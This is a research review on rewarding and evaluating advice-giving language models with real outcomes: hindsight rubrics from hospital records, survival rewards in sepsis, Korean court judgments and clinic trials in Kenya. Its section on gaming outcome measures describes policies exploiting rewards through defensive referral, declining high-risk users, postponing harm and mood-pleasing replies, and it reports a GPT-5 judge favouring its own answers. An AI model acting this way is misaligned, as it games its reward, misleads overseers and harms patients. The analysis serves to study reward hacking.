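All the repairs described so far judge an answer by reading it. A developer could instead judge the advice to the man on warfarin by finding out how he was a month later. Developers or researchers could show such outcomes to the person or model writing the rubric, use them as the reward, or keep them out of training and use them only to test the finished model. These uses need very different amounts of data, and a policy could exploit each of them differently.

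### Rubrics written from the later record

A hospital record contains a decision and what followed it. In *CLR-voyance* (May 2026), Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues cut such records in two, usually near the middle of the stay. The policy receives only the earlier part. A language model with access to the whole record writes a question about the patient, a reference answer and a rubric. The earlier part must contain enough to answer the question, and at least one later event must support the reference answer.

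Suppose a patient has taken the antibiotic vancomycin for three days, her kidneys are getting worse, and the question is whether to change the dose. The later record shows that her doctors lengthened the gap between doses that evening. The rubric might give 9 points for recommending a lower dose or a longer gap, give 5 for measuring the drug's level in her blood, and deduct 8 for continuing unchanged. A rubric writer who saw only the first three days would have had to guess what her doctors did.

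"Outcome" in this method means what the care team did next, which may not have been the best choice. An answer that recommends switching to a drug that is safer for the kidneys would score at most 5 of the 14 points, even if switching was the better plan. Nagar and colleagues also excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the later record would show successful care. But patients can recover despite a poor decision, and the excluded cases could have shown which decisions went badly.

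Hindsight can also make a rubric unfair. If the laboratory reported the next day that the infection needed a different drug, a criterion requiring that drug would reward a lucky guess. The rule that the question must be answerable from the earlier part is meant to prevent this, but a language model applies the rule and may make mistakes.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on new patients from the same database:

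| Model | Rubric score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 75.3% |
| After GRPO | 78.0% |
| After GRPO and merging | 84.9% |
| GPT-5 | 77.8% |

Most of the gain came from merging, which blends the changes made in training back into the original model. The researchers merge because specialized training tends to weaken general abilities. With a second, smaller model, MedGemma-4B, the gain came from GRPO instead, which raised the score from 27.0% to 63.4%. Merging did not change that score.

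Using the later record didn't remove the incentive to write more. The merged model's answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with 3,000 for GPT-5, and its largest lead was on completeness (80.9 against 59.6). Nagar and colleagues think the rubric reward pushed the policy towards exhaustive lists. However, the merged model triggered slightly fewer of the rubrics' negative criteria than GPT-5 (1.30% against 1.79%).

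### What four physicians preferred

Two orthopaedic surgeons then compared answers about spine cases, and two family doctors compared answers about obesity cases. None of them knew which model had written which answer. The table shows how often they preferred the merged model.

| Compared with | Surgeons | Family doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 89.5% | 62.7% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model | 94.2% | 82.2% |
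| GPT-5 | 85.6% | 48.0% |

The first row, like the ResidencyRL audit, compares a trained model with the model it was trained from. Both pairs of doctors preferred the trained model, but by very different margins, and their comments suggest why. The surgeons wanted exhaustive answers because "missing something is medical negligence". The family doctors wanted the answer first and objected to long lists of tests that their clinics couldn't afford. The surgeons may therefore have preferred the trained model partly because its answers were longer.

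The doctors also found dangerous patterns in the model's advice. It sometimes proposed a new drug without mentioning those the patient already took, which is especially risky with opioids. It also read too much into possible signs of a heart attack and recommended aggressive treatment.

Agreement was higher on the rubrics than on the grading. The doctors rated 89.1% of the criteria relevant, with a kappa of 0.70 between raters. When they graded the model's answers, the automatic judge matched their verdicts 76.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.42. Nagar and colleagues call this "substantial", but a kappa of 0.42 is usually considered moderate on the scale they cite, and chance alone would give about 60% agreement. GPT-5 was an especially poor judge of preferences because it chose its own answer over the trained model's in every comparison between the two.

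### Survival as the reward

Rewarding outcomes directly would avoid the need for a rubric. The best-studied examples are models that choose doses in intensive care rather than write advice. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 25,370 intensive care stays with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, the model picks one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. Under a survival reward, it receives nothing until the end, then +R if the patient lived or −R if the patient died.

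A record covers up to 72 hours, so a single reward may apply to as many as 18 decisions. If the patient survives, a harmful early dose gets nearly as much credit as the dose that saved her. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) call this the credit assignment problem in *MEDR*.

The delay would be a problem for a chatbot even with one decision per patient. If each update had to wait 14 days for results, a training run of 300 steps would take eleven and a half years. Developers could use old records instead, as the sepsis researchers do, but those records don't show what would have happened under treatments that nobody gave.

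Outcomes are also confounded, meaning that a third factor affects both the advice and the result. Suppose a chatbot sends 1,000 people with chest pain to hospital and 20 of them die, while it tells 9,000 others to rest at home and 9 of them die. The death rate is 2% in the first group and 0.1% in the second because the chatbot correctly sent the sickest people to hospital. A reward for survival that ignored how sick people were would teach the chatbot to send fewer people to hospital.

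GRPO normally compares several answers to the same question, which would avoid this problem, but a person can follow only one of them. Developers would have to choose at random which answer each person receives, which is hard to justify when one answer looks dangerous.

People may also ignore the advice. If the model tells a man to go to hospital and he refuses and dies at home, a reward based on survival penalizes the model for that advice. Recording whether he followed it helps, but people who follow medical advice often differ in other ways from those who don't.

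Even a perfectly measured survival reward ignores how patients were treated and how well they recovered. Xu and colleagues warn that a policy may keep patients alive through excessive treatment, which they call a "Pyrrhic Victory". Tan and colleagues compared the survival reward with one learned from discharge summaries, the notes doctors write when a patient leaves. A language model read each summary and rated the whole course of illness from 1 (death after a rapid decline that doctors might have prevented) to 5 (a good recovery). Three clinicians checked 150 of these ratings and agreed with the model about as closely as with one another.

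The policies trained on the two rewards had similar associations with survival. But closer agreement with the policy trained on summaries was associated with faster recovery and less treatment, while the survival reward was associated with more aggressive treatment. The researchers found these associations in old records by measuring how far doctors' decisions differed from each policy's recommendations and whether patients fared worse when the difference was larger. They adjusted for age and severity, but sicker patients may still have received more treatment for reasons not in the records.

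### How many people it takes to detect a rare harm

Suppose 1.0% of people who follow a chatbot's advice come to serious harm, and a new version would lower that to 0.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs this many people:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.010 and p₂ = 0.008, n is about 35,000 people per group, or 70,000 in all. Researchers would then expect 350 harms with the old version and 280 with the new one. The difference between two such counts typically varies by about 25 through chance alone, so a gap of 70 is only just large enough to stand out from that variation.

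The number of people needed rises steeply when some ignore the advice. If only half act on the change, the average harm rate falls only to 0.9%, and each version needs about 148,000 people. Assigning whole clinics or clinicians instead of individual patients also raises the number, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

A developer could perhaps run a study of this size once, for an important release, but not to compare the checkpoints of a training run. Common outcomes, such as whether someone felt better after a week, are far more practical to measure.

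### Rewarding a court's reasoning or only its ruling

Some legal records show a later result that is public and definite. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) introduced LEGIT, a collection of 24,406 South Korean civil and administrative judgments. A model reads the facts and what the claimant wants, then predicts the court's order. A language model has already turned each judgment into a tree of issues, with the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion on each.

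An answer earns up to 10 points: five for correctly predicting the court's order, two for mentioning the issues the court considered, and three for reaching the court's conclusions on them. Suppose the court considered four issues in a claim against an insurer. An answer that covers all four, reaches the court's conclusion on three and predicts the wrong order earns 2 + 2.25, or 4.25 points. An answer that predicts the right order without discussing any issue earns 5. If only the order counted, the first answer would earn 0 and the second 10.

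Lee and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B once with each reward. The average score was 4.02 before training, 4.31 after training on the order alone and 4.77 after training on the full score. Some of the full score's advantage was expected because the test used the same ten-point scale. But the model trained on the full score also predicted the order correctly more often, which the shared scale less easily explains. A likely reason is that when all eight answers to a question predict the same wrong order, rewarding only the order gives GRPO nothing to learn from, while the full score can still distinguish between the answers if their reasoning differs in quality.

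The model trained with the full reward got more conclusions right but covered fewer issues, although mentioning an issue never loses points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model learned to avoid difficult issues because a mistake on one tends to make the conclusions that depend on it wrong. With one run per reward, it is unclear how stable either result is.

Lawyers graded consistently with the rubrics. Two groups of licensed lawyers who graded the same 44 answers had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best language models' agreement with the lawyers was 0.62 to 0.74. The judge used for testing was too lenient, often accepting a similar legal concept as the right one.

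LEGIT is better evidence about legal reasoning than about legal advice. The model receives facts drawn from the judgment, after a court has sorted out the evidence, whereas a client usually gives only one side of a dispute. LEGIT also leaves out cases where the judge had discretion over the result. And a client may be better off settling than winning in three years' time, which can't be determined by checking whether the model predicted the court's order correctly.

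### People using chatbots for medical decisions

Because outcomes are difficult to train on, most researchers have used people only to test finished models. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, with actions ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search.

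Given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming a relevant condition.

The conversations went wrong at two points. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important details. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer, perhaps because only a third of the conditions the models suggested were correct. A rubric that rewarded the model for mentioning a relevant condition would therefore have given credit about twice as often as people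 named one in their final answer.

Language models playing the users did better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to the human results. This is a reason to be cautious about training and testing with simulated patients, as ResidencyRL did. All three tested models are now out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current chatbots. The study also measured decisions about invented cases, which had no effect on anyone's health.

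### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a tool called AI Consult on real patients. It runs GPT-4o in the background while a clinician types notes, and shows a green, yellow or red signal if it finds a possible mistake. The clinician makes the final decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians who read the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of that group's patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. When GPT-4.1 graded the visits, the reductions were larger, at 19% for diagnostic errors and 22% for treatment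 errors. Penda and OpenAI staff ran the study together.

In a later randomized trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult. Experts judged which of the 9,691 enrolled patients had experienced treatment failure within 14 days.

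| Measure | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospitalization | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median satisfaction score | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician the odds of failure were 23% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. The directions probably differ because the trial randomized clinicians rather than patients, which left the groups uneven across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the tool's group and 401 to the other, and another contributed 90 and 585. The trial also lost track of 61 patients in the tool's group and 29 in the other, which is few compared with the total number of patients but not compared with the roughly 100 failures in each group.

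The notes improved much more clearly than the outcomes. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with the tool. Better notes may lead to better health too slowly or too rarely for this trial to detect, or the improvement may partly reflect better writing. Clinicians also often ignored the tool's advice. In 1,000 cases with a red alert, experts rated 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe, but clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%.

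Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinician who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. The child may need surgery, but an untreated defect might not have caused trouble within two weeks. Detecting modest effects on deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite.

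### Following personal advice

For personal advice, researchers can ask people what they did next. In a 2025 study, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute studied what people did after 20-minute conversations with an AI. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), participants reported following the AI's advice on matters such as health, careers and relationships. The quality of the advice therefore matters, but these reports of following it don't show whether it helped.

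Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a longer experiment in which 992 people discussed relationships with a model daily for five days. Some used a model that was given their earlier conversations, some used one that was given their answers to a long questionnaire, and the rest used one that was given neither. How close people felt to the model and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalization. The experiment measured attitudes and willingness to share information, so it can't show whether anyone's relationships improved.

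Participants drop out of longer studies. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion chatbot service Character.AI, but only 439 of them completed another survey about a year later. Researchers can correct for this statistically if they know enough about who left. A company that used its returning users' answers as outcome data would partly be rewarding its model for the kind of user who stays.

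### How a policy could game an outcome measure

An outcome is closer to what people want than a rubric score, but any measured outcome is still a proxy reward. The most obvious exploit is defensive referral. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people with headaches have an emergency. One model sends all of them to hospital, so it misses no emergencies but causes 9,900 unnecessary visits. Another sends 600, misses two emergencies and causes 502 unnecessary visits. If the measure counts only missed emergencies, the first model gets the higher reward. If each unnecessary visit counts as a fiftieth of a missed emergency, the first model's total harm is 198 and the second's is about 12.

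A model can also improve its measured results by avoiding difficult cases. Suppose 9,000 low-risk users suffer 18 harms and 1,000 high-risk users suffer 80, an overall rate of 0.98%. If the model declines to advise half of the high-risk users and the developer counts only those it advised, the rate falls to 0.61%, although nobody is safer. This fall is larger than the one that takes 70,000 people to detect. The developer can correct for this by counting everyone who asked, including those the model turned away.

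If the time limit for counting outcomes is short, a policy gains by postponing harm. A long limit can also backfire. Xu and colleagues point out that a policy that loses points for a death 60 days after discharge may learn that stabilizing and discharging patients is a mistake. They also expect a bonus for keeping blood pressure in a set range to encourage whatever drug raises blood pressure directly, whether or not the patient is recovering.

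Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to collect but probably the worst to train on. In the Kenyan trial, patients in both groups were equally satisfied, although experts judged one group's care to be better. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologize. *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025) proposes training models on well-being instead of proxies for it. But it measured short-term changes, and found that people became happier with chatbots that mirrored their emotions in an optimistic tone. A model rewarded for users' mood right after a conversation could learn that tone and encourage someone who is about to resign in anger.

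Using several outcomes makes reward hacking harder. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a study involving OpenAI, measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. A chatbot that made people feel less lonely by replacing their friends would do well on the loneliness measure but badly on time with other people.

### A staged scheme

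These methods could work in sequence, with the quick ones used often and the slow ones used only on models that pass the quick ones. Researchers have tried most of the steps, but none of the studies includes the whole sequence.

| Stage | Who proposed or tried it | What remains untried or unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Write training rubrics from the later record | Nagar and colleagues trained with them | Including patients whose care went badly |
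| Reward conclusions that a later record can confirm, along with the reasoning | Lee and colleagues trained on court judgments | Whether it improves advice to clients |
| Test the model with real people on written cases | Bean and colleagues tried it and recommend it before public release | Whether success predicts better health |
| Randomize real use and follow everyone | Agweyu and colleagues | Direct advice to patients, with no clinician in between |
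| Watch for rare harms after release | Agweyu and colleagues call for larger studies | A study large enough to detect them |

Researchers could add proper scoring rules at the second stage, wherever a model states a probability that can be checked against later events. At the third stage, they could check for missing actions as well as harmful ones, as *First, do NOHARM* does with written cases.

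When a model fails one of the later stages, it is safer to find out which advice caused the harm, correct the rubric and test the new model on different people. Developers will be tempted to train on the results instead, but doing so repeatedly with the same trial data would turn the trial into another score to exploit. Before the test starts, they should also publish the outcomes, the time limit and the rules for handling participants whose results are missing, so that they can't later pick whichever measure improved.

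The main measure would still be hard to choose. Agweyu and colleagues call this an open question for a tool that covers all of primary care. A measure specific to one disease leaves out most of what such a tool does. Deaths and hospital stays can be counted for every patient, but they are too rare for most trials to detect a difference.
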